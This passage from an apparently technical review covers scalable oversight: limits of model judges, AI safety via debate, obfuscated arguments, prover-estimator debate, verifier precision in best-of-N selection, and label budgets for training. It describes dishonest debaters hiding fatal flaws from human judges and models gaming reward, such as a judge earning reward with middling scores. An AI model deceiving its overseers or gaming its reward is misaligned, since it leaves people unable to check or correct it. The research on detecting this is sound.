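In the example, this comes to about 10.6. Grading 105 proofs and scoring about 1,100 gives the same precision for roughly $22,100, 29% less than human grading alone.

With a correlation of 0.6, the judge saves money only if each score costs less than a ninth as much as a human grading, or about $22 here. The *PaperBench* judge cost $66 per submission, and at that price the developer would do better to spend the whole budget on mathematicians.

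### Why the saving is often less than double

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data* (2024) that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, the savings were even smaller. This is a problem for anyone testing a new model that may be better than every available judge.

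A small example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 solutions right. A judge that accepts everything is correct 90% of the time but gives the developer no information. The most informative judge with the same accuracy rejects all ten wrong solutions and ten right ones. The developer then knows that the 80 accepted solutions are right and is unsure only about the 20 rejected ones, half of which are right. The variance per grading falls from 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, a factor of 1.8. In general, the limit is twice the model's accuracy, so it approaches two for a nearly perfect model. If the judge's ten mistakes are evenly split between false accepts and false rejects, the factor is only about 1.25.

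The argument applies whenever the judge, even with its verdicts reversed, is no more accurate than one that always gives the same verdict. On yes-or-no questions, a judge that works out its own answer is right about the model exactly when that answer is right. If the model is usually right and the judge answers no better, the judge is no more accurate than one that accepts everything. With many possible answers, a judge can be right about the model even when its own answer is wrong, because it will still correctly reject a different wrong answer.

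The bound doesn't apply to a judge that is clearly better than the model, and it may not apply to one that has a reference solution. Even then, the saving isn't always large. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with its mistakes evenly split between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, cuts the number of human judgements needed by a factor of about five if the model is right 55% of the time, but only about two if the model is right 90% of the time.

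The bound also assumes a right-or-wrong grade. For a rubric total, the saving depends on how closely the judge's totals track the human ones, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the number of human grades needed by a factor of about five. The same limit applies to a judge that gives confidence scores if no way of turning the scores into verdicts beats accepting everything, because solutions at every score are then at least as likely to be right as wrong.

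Choosing which solutions to grade can save much more. In the example with 20 rejected solutions, four-fifths of random gradings go to accepted solutions, which are all correct. A developer who knew this could have graders check only the rejected solutions, raising the saving from a factor of 1.8 to 9, but it is difficult to know. In the example with evenly split mistakes, the best division of the gradings saves only a factor of about 1.4.

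### Debate over a single answer

The developer can't tell from any of this whether a particular ungraded proof is correct. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, addresses that problem by having two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the hope is that a person who couldn't have judged the answer alone can judge the dispute.

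The paper treats debate as a kind of *interactive proof*, in which a weak verifier questions much more powerful provers that it doesn't trust. If the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, a verifier that runs in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving them takes exponentially long. When the paper was published, the evidence was almost entirely theoretical. The only experiment used images of handwritten digits, and trials with human judges came later.

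A debate can shorten a long argument. Suppose a company has 1,024 expense claims and wants to know the total amount its policy allows across them. A person has to judge each claim, which takes five minutes, so judging them all would take about 85 hours. Debater A says the total is $61,340, and debater B says this is $40 too high.

A has to state the running total after 512 claims. B, who has also worked through the claims, agrees with that figure, so the error must be in the second half. A then states the running total after 768 claims. B says this is already $40 too high, so the error lies between claims 513 and 768. Each round halves the range in dispute, and after ten rounds only claim 701 is left, a $40 dinner that A has allowed. The grader reads the claim and the policy, and B wins if the policy excludes the dinner.

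She has spent five minutes instead of 85 hours. If A's total is wrong, at least one half must contain an error in every round, and an honest B can keep choosing that half until it reaches the wrong step. If A's total is right and A reports every running total correctly, any step B ends up disputing will be correct.

### What doubly-efficient debate requires

Assuming unlimited computing power makes theorems easier to prove but doesn't help in training a real system. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) replace this assumption with a limit on the work the honest debater has to do. They model human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. A task is a set of instructions that may call the oracle many times, and T is the number of steps needed to carry them out.

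In their simplest protocol, A writes out all T steps, B points to one it considers wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. Even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, the honest debater needs only on the order of T × log T computing steps, which is little more than it takes to do the task once. The number of human judgements per debate stays constant as T grows.

The debaters use human judgement at many steps, but they predict a person's answers instead of asking for them. The theorem therefore assumes that their predictions are very accurate. It also assumes that the whole argument can be written as steps that a person could check, and that the person's answers are the right standard. The paper leaves open what happens if people are systematically wrong about some questions.

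People also disagree, so a second protocol gives each answer a probability. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on caffeine and learning. A leaves out one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If B objects, the question goes to raters, and A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

This requires more human judgement. Small errors in the predicted probabilities can add up over a long task, so the number of human answers needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly a small change in those probabilities can change the final result. If K grows in proportion to T, as it can in the worst case, the saving disappears. Even when K = 1, the constants in the published protocol give about 20 million human answers to settle one objection. A tighter analysis could presumably reduce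 that a great deal. The number is "constant" only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts how much of a debate the verifier has to read. For a calculation of a million elementary logical operations, the verifier has to read at most 23 bits, of which 20 identify the operation B disputes and three give its output and two inputs. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much time a person needs, since a single yes-or-no question about a lemma could take a mathematician an afternoon.

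Two debaters may not always be necessary. The classic theorems about single-prover proofs fail when the task depends on a black box such as human judgement, so the 2023 protocols rely on competition between debaters. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops efficient single-prover protocols for such tasks.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the expenses debate, B can find the bad claim because it has checked all 1,024. An AI system may instead reach its answer by a shortcut, while an argument that a person could check would be far too long to write out. The original hope was that debaters could show that the argument was sound by exploring a small part of it.

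In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano explained why this may fail. They had tested debates with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors in a reasonable time. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these two reasons is false but can't say which, because knowing that would help to factor the number. Splitting the range further doesn't help, because almost every small range the grader might look at really does contain no factor.

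Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a grader could probably see through this case, since factoring is known to be hard. They were more worried by debates about physics questions, where they could build dishonest arguments that looked just like honest ones. To build one, a debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

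Honest arguments can be long and fragile too, so the grader can't reject every complicated argument. She can't rely on spot checks either, because if one step in 1,000 is wrong, 20 random checks will find it 2% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that such debates can be trusted only if the argument is short enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

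Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making A write out the full argument in steps that people could check. B can then go through all of them. That works for 1,024 expense claims, but the method cannot be used to judge arguments too long to write down.

### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to recover some of that hope by changing B's job. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. In the last round, a human judge settles the question.

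The prover earns a reward when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error. Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same one level down, the error shrinks to about 0.01. So the prover gains little from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

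But this defence could also defeat an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one, an estimator that gives each a 90% chance can cast serious doubt on the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each part. The protocol therefore needs *stability*. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A conclusion that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10. In the paper's example of a stable argument, the claim is that a majority of studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. Changing that conclusion would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4.

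An honest prover must also be able to answer every subquestion that comes up. When both conditions hold, the theorem guarantees it a minimum reward. When they fail, a good estimator still beats wrong arguments on average, but the protocol may also reject correct ones. These conditions are a serious restriction for mathematics, where one false lemma can invalidate a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and use debate for the rest.

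Stability also affects how much human judgement training needs, since each debate ends with a human judgement. With d levels of subclaims, the number of debates before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power d. For three levels of ten subclaims, leaving out constant factors, that is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and about 1,000 if ρ is 10. Stability helps only when the number of subclaims, q, is much larger than ρ. However, the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2 to the power 3q, which is about a billion for ten subclaims. The bound may be loose, but as it stands, it guarantees feasible computation only for a few subclaims, not the many needed to benefit from stability.

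The result also calls for caution because its guarantee covers average rewards over many questions, not the verdict in every debate. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of constructing one needs the true answers, so training would have to find one some other way. The July 2026 revision also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, using a new definition of stability.

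### An average and a verdict

The factor-of-two bound applies to the number of gradings a developer needs to estimate an average, however long each one takes. It doesn't limit debate, which tries to make each item quicker to judge. If a debate reduced a two-hour grading to ten minutes without making the verdict less accurate, the same grading time would cover twelve times as many proofs. A developer could then add a model judge and reduce the number of gradings by up to another factor of two, or more with a good enough judge.

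The weaknesses of debate don't affect the statistical method either. An obfuscated argument can prevent the grader from settling a proof by debate. But if she correctly grades a random 100 of 10,000 proofs in full, the estimate for all 10,000 is unbiased, although it doesn't identify which of the other 9,900 are wrong.

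## Experiments: many parallel attempts and imperfect selection

How much work a search takes depends on how often the model succeeds and how well the verifier separates correct attempts from wrong ones. Researchers have measured both, mostly on tasks with known answers, where checking thousands of attempts takes almost no effort. More attempts reliably produce more correct solutions, but picking them out from the wrong ones is much harder.

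### Coverage and selection

*Coverage* is the probability that at least one of the sampled attempts is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 attempts per problem on four sets of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 per problem on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues from GitHub.

Drawing k attempts once and looking for a correct one gives a noisy estimate of coverage. The team instead used a standard formula that averages over every way of choosing k attempts from the N available. If C of the N attempts at a problem are correct, then

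pass@k = 1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k).

The fraction is the share of possible sets of attempts that contain no correct attempt. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 120 possible sets of three contain neither of them, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. Coverage on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

On most tasks, coverage roughly followed the curve

c ≈ exp(a × k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to each model and task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, reached 82.9% coverage with 100 attempts on problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and 98.44% with 10,000. On a curve through those two points, each tenfold increase in attempts removes about 70% of the remaining failures. The same curve predicts 11% for a single attempt, though, while the model's real rate is about 27%, so the law is only approximate.

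Selection improved far less on the same problems. The team tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer a reward model scored highest, and combining the two methods. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised the success rate by at most 0.91 points, from 40.50% to 41.41%. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears only three times in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model selected few such answers.

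The results on SWE-bench Lite look better because the benchmark has automatic tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best published system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. But the 56% counts an issue as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passed the benchmark's tests, and someone fixing a new bug may not have such tests. For about 11% of the issues, some tests gave different results on different runs of the same code.

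Another weakness of coverage on MATH is that it includes lucky guesses, because only the final answer is graded. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that was right 0.27% of the time, reached 57% coverage with 10,000 attempts. Guessing probably explains less of the larger models' success. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct answers to easier, school-level problems and found valid reasoning in 96.

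### Tests that accept wrong code

A unit test runs a program on chosen inputs, so a wrong program passes if those inputs don't trigger its bug. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how much this matters on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short coding tasks. They took programs that passed each benchmark's original tests and ran them on a much larger set of tests. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution also converted them to whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

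Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For some models, even an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so those models could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they made.

The team then scored a correct program as 1 point, a wrong program that passed the original tests as −4, and a failure to find any passing program as 0. At this cost-benefit ratio of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested, even if computing were free.

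With those payoffs, submitting a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. Easy tasks usually yield a passing program within the first few attempts. The remaining tasks are hard, and a program that passes on the fortieth attempt is more likely to be a wrong one that the tests failed to catch. Extra attempts therefore mostly add programs that fall below the 80% threshold. Stroebl and colleagues chose the ratio of 4 as an illustration, and the best number of attempts was much higher for some models when the penalty for a mistake was small.

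### Selecting the highest score

Best-of-N with a reward model picks the attempt with the highest score, but selecting too hard on that score can make the result worse. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Gao and colleagues of how optimising against a reward model can lower true performance.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose 20% of attempts are correct and score 8, and 79% are wrong and score 5. The other 1% are also wrong but score 10 because they have a feature that the reward model overrates. Selecting the highest-scoring of N attempts succeeds if at least one is correct and none is overrated, which has probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N. That is 20% for one attempt, 83% for 14, 37% for 100 and 5% for 300.

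Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that, in general, success approaches the accuracy of the attempts at the very top of the score range as N grows. A reward model that is good on average can still fail on those attempts.

Something similar happens with real reward models. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) drew 100 attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and chose the attempt that ten leading reward models scored highest on average. The chosen attempts were right on 75.4% of the problems, compared with 78.0% for the first attempts. The same method improved accuracy on two of the other three benchmarks.

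Stopping at the right number of attempts would avoid the damage, but finding that number requires some correct verdicts, from an answer key or a grader, as well as the scores. Ye and Benton's method uses expert verdicts this way during training.

### The precision ceiling

A verifier that accepts or rejects attempts has a limit too. Iyengar considers a system that makes N attempts, picks at random among those the verifier accepts, and fails if it accepts none. Its chance of submitting a correct answer is

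S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N),

where a is the chance that an attempt is correct and the verifier accepts it, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it, right or wrong. (In the earlier formula for the cost of a search, s stood for what is called a here, and q for what is called s.)

The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt, since (1 − s)^N is the chance that it rejects them all. More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but don't change the first, so the product approaches a/s, the *precision ceiling*.

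In the earlier search, one attempt in 50 was correct, and the screen passed 80% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones. That gives a = 0.016 and s = 0.065, so the ceiling is 0.016/0.065, or 24.6%. If the screen passed only 1% of wrong attempts, the ceiling would be 62.0%.

| Attempts | Coverage | Success, 5% of wrong attempts pass | Success, 1% of wrong attempts pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
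| 10 | 18% | 12.0% | 14.3% |
| 50 | 64% | 23.8% | 45.2% |
| 100 | 87% | 24.6% | 57.5% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

With the weaker screen, attempts after the fiftieth add almost nothing. Raising the model's own success rate from 2% to 10% would lift the ceiling from 25% to 64%.

A low ceiling is tolerable if a person checks the accepted attempts and the developer can provide about four gradings per correct attempt, as in the earlier search with the weaker screen. It is much worse if the system submits its choice without human review.

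Under this selection rule, more attempts don't raise a task's chance of success once the verifier has accepted one, because later accepted attempts are no more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted attempt gave about the same success rate with 5–25% less computation.

### Errors that come together

The formula describes one task with known error rates. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 27% on MATH, but its success rate varies widely between problems. If every problem had a 27% success rate, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

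Uneven difficulty also lowers the precision ceiling. Suppose half the tasks have a 50% success rate and half have 0.1%. With the 5% screen, the ceilings are 94% and 1.6%, which average 48%. Putting the average success rate of 25% into the formula would give 84%.

Different models tend to fail on the same problems, so a second model solves fewer of the first one's failures than a developer might hope. On MATH, the success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across problems. If their failures were independent, splitting the attempts between the two would raise coverage by about 5 points, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Newer and more varied systems also have failures in common. SWE-bench Verified, another set of GitHub issues, has 500 issues, and 26 of them were not solved by any of the 175 systems whose results Iyengar examined.

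Model judges also make many of the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. Another judge will usually accept those answers too.

As a model improves, fixed tests catch a smaller share of its wrong answers. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' accepted programs are wrong more often. These findings can both be true because the first is a percentage of wrong programs and the second is a percentage of accepted programs. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs would be wrong, but only 3% of the strong one's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs.

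### When more judge calls lower precision

The usual way to reduce random error is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. This makes each answer's most likely verdict more certain, including when that verdict is wrong. Iyengar shows that k calls lower the precision ceiling, compared with one call, exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1,

where F_k is the chance that a majority of k calls accepts a wrong answer, and T_k is the chance that it accepts a correct one. In other words, more calls do harm if they multiply false accepts by more than they multiply true ones.

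In one of Iyengar's examples, 40% of answers are correct. Judges always accept 90% of the correct answers and always reject the other 10%, so extra calls don't change those verdicts. Of the wrong answers, 60% look convincing, and each call has a 75% chance of accepting them. The chance is 5% for the other wrong answers. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers on average. A very large number of calls would accept all of the convincing ones and none of the others, which would raise that share to 60% and lower the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

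Extra calls can also help when false accepts rise. If each correct answer instead has a 60% chance of passing any given call, a majority vote over many calls accepts all of them. True accepts then grow by two-thirds and false accepts by 28%, so the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Real judges showed both patterns. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine multiplied false accepts by 1.052 and true accepts by 1.026. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the effects were small and the average ceiling hardly changed, so the extra calls mostly wasted money. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut false accepts by a quarter and raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 attempts, a benefit that testing only on MATH-500 would have missed.

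### Choosing a plan from a labelled sample

The best plan depends on the task, so Iyengar's method, SPLIT, uses a labelled pilot to choose it. A plan sets the number of attempts, the models that make them, and the number of judge calls or the score an attempt needs to pass. In the pilot, the developer draws a few dozen attempts at each of a sample of tasks, records which are correct and which the verifier accepts, and fits the success formula with the correlations included. SPLIT then predicts the success of each plan within the budget.

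Iyengar tested SPLIT on seven benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and software engineering, using attempts and verdicts that other teams had released. In most allocation tests, SPLIT used 32 attempts per task from half of the tasks to make a plan for the other half. Iyengar measured each plan's *regret*, which is how many percentage points its success rate fell below that of the best plan in hindsight.

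| Task and verifier | SPLIT's regret | Fixed rule | Rule's regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
| CodeContests (programming), public tests | 0.62 | always use the strongest model | 0.94 |
| MATH-500, model judges | 0.06 | one judge call per attempt | 0.10 |
| MATH-500, model judges | 0.06 | nine judge calls per attempt | 1.69 |
| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | one judge call per attempt | 2.58 |
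| GPQA, model judges | 0.02 | nine judge calls per attempt | 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified, model judge | 0.33 | accept scores above 0.5 | 2.62 |

The 12-point loss on MATH from "always use the strongest model" is the most striking result but the least persuasive. It occurs because the smallest budgets don't cover even one attempt by that model, so the rule submits nothing. A sensible developer would switch to a cheaper model. On CodeContests with real tests, the difference between SPLIT and this rule was not statistically significant.

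The software result is more useful. With one attempt per issue, requiring a judge score above 0.5 cut the share of issues fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. SPLIT used no judge for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This required the right statistical model, since a version that assumed the judge was equally accurate on every issue had a regret of 2.36, little better than the fixed threshold.

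SPLIT is better at ranking plans than at predicting how well they will do. Its forecasts of both coverage and selection by highest score were slightly worse than those of a fitted power law. Its formula also assumes that attempts at the same task are independent, which near-identical answers would violate. The pilot must also resemble later use. When a small pilot contained only the oldest software agents, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer ones.

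### How much better selection can recover

The gap between coverage and selection is partly due to poor selection methods, and newer methods close much of it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combine 33 reward models and model judges in Weaver, which selects an answer from many attempts. With 100 attempts per question from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver selected a correct answer for 87.7% of questions on average across four benchmarks. The first attempt scored 68.4%, a majority vote 72.2% and a perfect selector 91.9%. Weaver closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection.

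Weaver gives more weight to more accurate judges, and it estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree. Suppose two judges make independent mistakes. If each is right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of attempts. If each is right 60% of the time, they agree on 52%. With enough judges, the agreement rates alone show which ones are reliable, provided that most do better than chance. Weaver needs correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, to estimate how often attempts are right.

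Independence is a doubtful assumption because many wrong answers convinced six of Iyengar's eight judges. If two judges always made the same mistakes, the method would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy. Weaver can also group questions by their ratio of correct to incorrect attempts and fit separate weights for each group. A developer without an answer key would have to estimate that ratio another way.

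Iyengar also tried selecting the attempt with the highest released Weaver score. On MATH-500, this reached 86–93%, compared with about 81% for selection by model judges. On GPQA, it reached about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, but they used a smaller subset of the questions and attempts from a newer model, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a good score on one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

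Running all 33 judges on 100 attempts takes about 35 exaFLOPs per question, where an exaFLOP is 10^18 arithmetic operations. A small model trained to imitate Weaver's scores needs about 1 exaFLOP and kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance on GPQA Diamond. The paper reports a 99.97% reduction in compute, but those figures imply about 97%. The small model was trained on other questions from the same benchmark, so it may not do as well on a new kind of task.

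Another approach is to judge attempts side by side. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a model scoring its own attempts one at a time often gives most of them full marks. On one programming problem, 12 of 16 attempts received 10 out of 10, although only four were correct. In V1, the model sees two attempts together and scores both. A large difference between the scores counts for more than a small one. Later comparisons pair attempts with similar results so far, as in a Swiss chess tournament. For 16 attempts, V1 uses between 16 and 48 comparisons instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair.

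On SWE-bench Lite, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each of 300 issues and then judged them from the issue description and the code changes alone. Taking the first fix solved 26.3% of the issues, scoring the fixes separately solved 28.3%, and comparing them with each other solved 33.3%, or 15 more issues than separate scoring. In other tests, comparison beat separate scoring by up to 10 points, and extra comparisons helped most on hard problems.

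These comparisons need no labels. Singh and colleagues also trained a model to write and compare programs at the same time, which did require labels, so they used 24,000 problems with tests. Without safeguards against over-optimisation, the model could earn reward as a judge by giving every program a middling score, or by writing empty programs that were easy to recognise as wrong. The team therefore rewarded only confident, accurate scores and trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program. The trained model also scored up to 8.7 points higher at writing programs in a single attempt than a model given ordinary training.

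*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from each comparison. It averages all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of using only the score the judge writes down. Two attempts might both have 14 out of 20 as their most likely score, but if the judge gives more probability to 15 for one of them, the average breaks the tie. An ordinary judge gave tied scores in 27% of comparisons on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

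With 20 score levels, the judge preferred the successful attempt to the failed one in 77.5% of pairs, up from 73.1% with the coarsest scoring. Combining three criteria raised accuracy to 78.3%, compared with about 76% for the best single criterion. Even with these modest gains, the judge chose the wrong attempt in more than a fifth of pairs.

The full method scored 86.5% on Terminal-Bench V2 and 78.2% on SWE-bench Verified. A perfect selector would reach 98.9% on Terminal-Bench if it could choose among attempts from every system on the leaderboard, but the limit may be different for the attempts the full method chose from.

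The method needs no extra training or labels, but it can use many model calls. Its tournament compares every attempt with a few early leaders. With 20 attempts and three leaders, that takes 74 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 190. If each comparison used three criteria and 16 repeats, the tournament would take 3,552 scoring calls for one task. Those calls could still cost far less than having an expert read 20 long attempts.

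### Selecting without an answer key

All the success rates in these experiments come from answer keys or automatic tests. Some of the methods also use correct answers before they select anything. SPLIT uses them for its pilot, Weaver for its 1% of labelled questions, and V1 for its training. V1's untrained comparisons and Kwok and colleagues' selection method don't need correct answers, so a developer could apply them to proofs or research plans today, but it is unknown how well they would work. The benchmarks mostly test for a correct final answer or a program that passes its tests, while a person grading a proof has to judge the argument itself.

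SPLIT would be expensive to use on work that only people can judge. Its pilot for MATH had 64 tasks with 32 attempts each, or 2,048 labels per model. At the $200 per grading assumed earlier, those labels would cost about $410,000. A developer can measure how well an existing system selects for only $20,000, by running it on 100 tasks and having a grader check the one attempt it chooses for each. This gives the success rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

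A sample of that size could detect an improvement as large as Weaver's over majority voting. It would usually miss V1's five-point gain on SWE-bench Lite, and most differences between plans in the SPLIT experiments are even smaller.

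## Experiments: cheap and expensive labels on a fixed budget

A labelling budget can buy a few careful judgements or many rough ones. A wrong judgement affects only one answer when developers use it just to choose among finished attempts, but in training it also teaches the model something false. Developers can rarely buy only careful judgements, because current reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt.

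### Comparisons of short clips

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari video games without showing them the true score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned to give each moment of a clip a number, so that the clip totals R₁ and R₂ predicted the contractors' choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

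A clip whose total reward is one point higher should be preferred about 73% of the time. The agent then trained on the reward model's scores while new comparisons kept coming in.

Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. On eight robotics tasks, 700 comparisons gave results close to those from training on the true reward. The Atari games used 5,500 comparisons each, and the human time per task ranged from 30 minutes to five hours. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

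According to the abstract in the paper and its preprint, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. The version on the conference's web page gives about 0.1%, which fits the roughly thousandfold reduction described in the paper's conclusion.

The Atari results were uneven. The method never matched ordinary reinforcement learning on Space Invaders or Breakout, even with simulated comparisons based on the true score. With human comparisons, the agent failed to get past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Human comparisons worked better than the true score on the driving game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

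Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training worked badly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score. On some tasks, choosing clips on which several reward models' predictions differed, a form of active learning, worked worse than choosing clips at random.

The method was cheap largely because a non-expert could judge a clip in seconds. If each comparison required grading two proofs at $200 each, 700 comparisons would cost $280,000.

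### Weak labels, good labels, or both

On harder tasks, a developer may have to accept some less accurate labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how to divide a budget between good labels and "weak" ones that are cheaper but often wrong. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer to a science question is correct. The good labels were the benchmarks' answers, and the weak ones came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B.

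They priced a good label at $1 and a weak label at $0.10. These are notional dollars, since the expert labels they have in mind would cost far more. They trained Llama-3 8B, a model about 16 times larger than the weak labeller, on the weak labels first and then on the good ones. The best way to spend the money depended on the budget:

- **Up to $64, buy only weak labels.** The choice is between 64 good labels and 640 weak ones, and 64 are too few for the model to learn the task.
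- **From $256 to $512, buy both.** There is enough money for the model to learn most of what weak labels can teach it, so the remaining money does more good if it buys accurate ones.
- **From $1,024, buy only good labels.** The developer can now afford enough of them to train the model almost fully.

The paper's accuracy table shows how the mix changes for this basic method, averaged over three tasks. The last two columns below are estimates of what each budget buys if the developer spends all of it.

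| Budget | Accuracy | Share of labels that are weak | Weak labels | Good labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% | 170 | 0 |
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 650 | 0 |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about 1,220 | about 135 |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | about 420 | about 980 |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 0 | 4,097 |

With a budget of $257, the best mix has 90% weak labels, but about half the money goes to good ones. At $1,025, the best mix has 30% weak labels. These cost only about $42, or 4% of the budget, so the result largely fits the advice to buy only good labels.

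Putting two worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 70% to 75% at a budget of $65, with no extra spending on labels. Another method used the expensive labels for the questions on which the model was least confident after training on the cheap ones. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at $257 but made no difference at $1,025. It also takes longer, because the experts can't start labeling until the first stage of training has finished.

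If the same pattern held with good labels at $200 and weak ones at $20, a developer should buy only weak labels with a budget of up to about $13,000 and only good ones with a budget of about $205,000 or more. The pattern may not hold, though, because the experiments covered only yes-or-no questions and the models already knew much of what they needed from their original training. Mallen and Belrose argue that the labels mostly brought out this knowledge. A model that has to learn something new may need many more good labels. Accuracy also stayed below 90%, so the results don't show which labels a developer would need to reach 99%.

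The price of the weak labels also excludes the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model that produced them. Those would cost $8,000 at the paper's prices, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. Leaving them out is reasonable if the model simulates a hurried person who already knows the task, but a developer who has to build the weak labeller would need to count them. A hurried person may also make different mistakes from a small model. When the weak labels came from a larger and better model, mixing them with expensive labels helped less, because the weak labels were more useful on their own.

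### Training on weak labels alone

Mallen and Belrose built on work by Burns and colleagues (2023) on *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels often became more accurate than those labels. The usual explanation is that the strong model already represents the task well, and the weak labels only need to show it which task to do.

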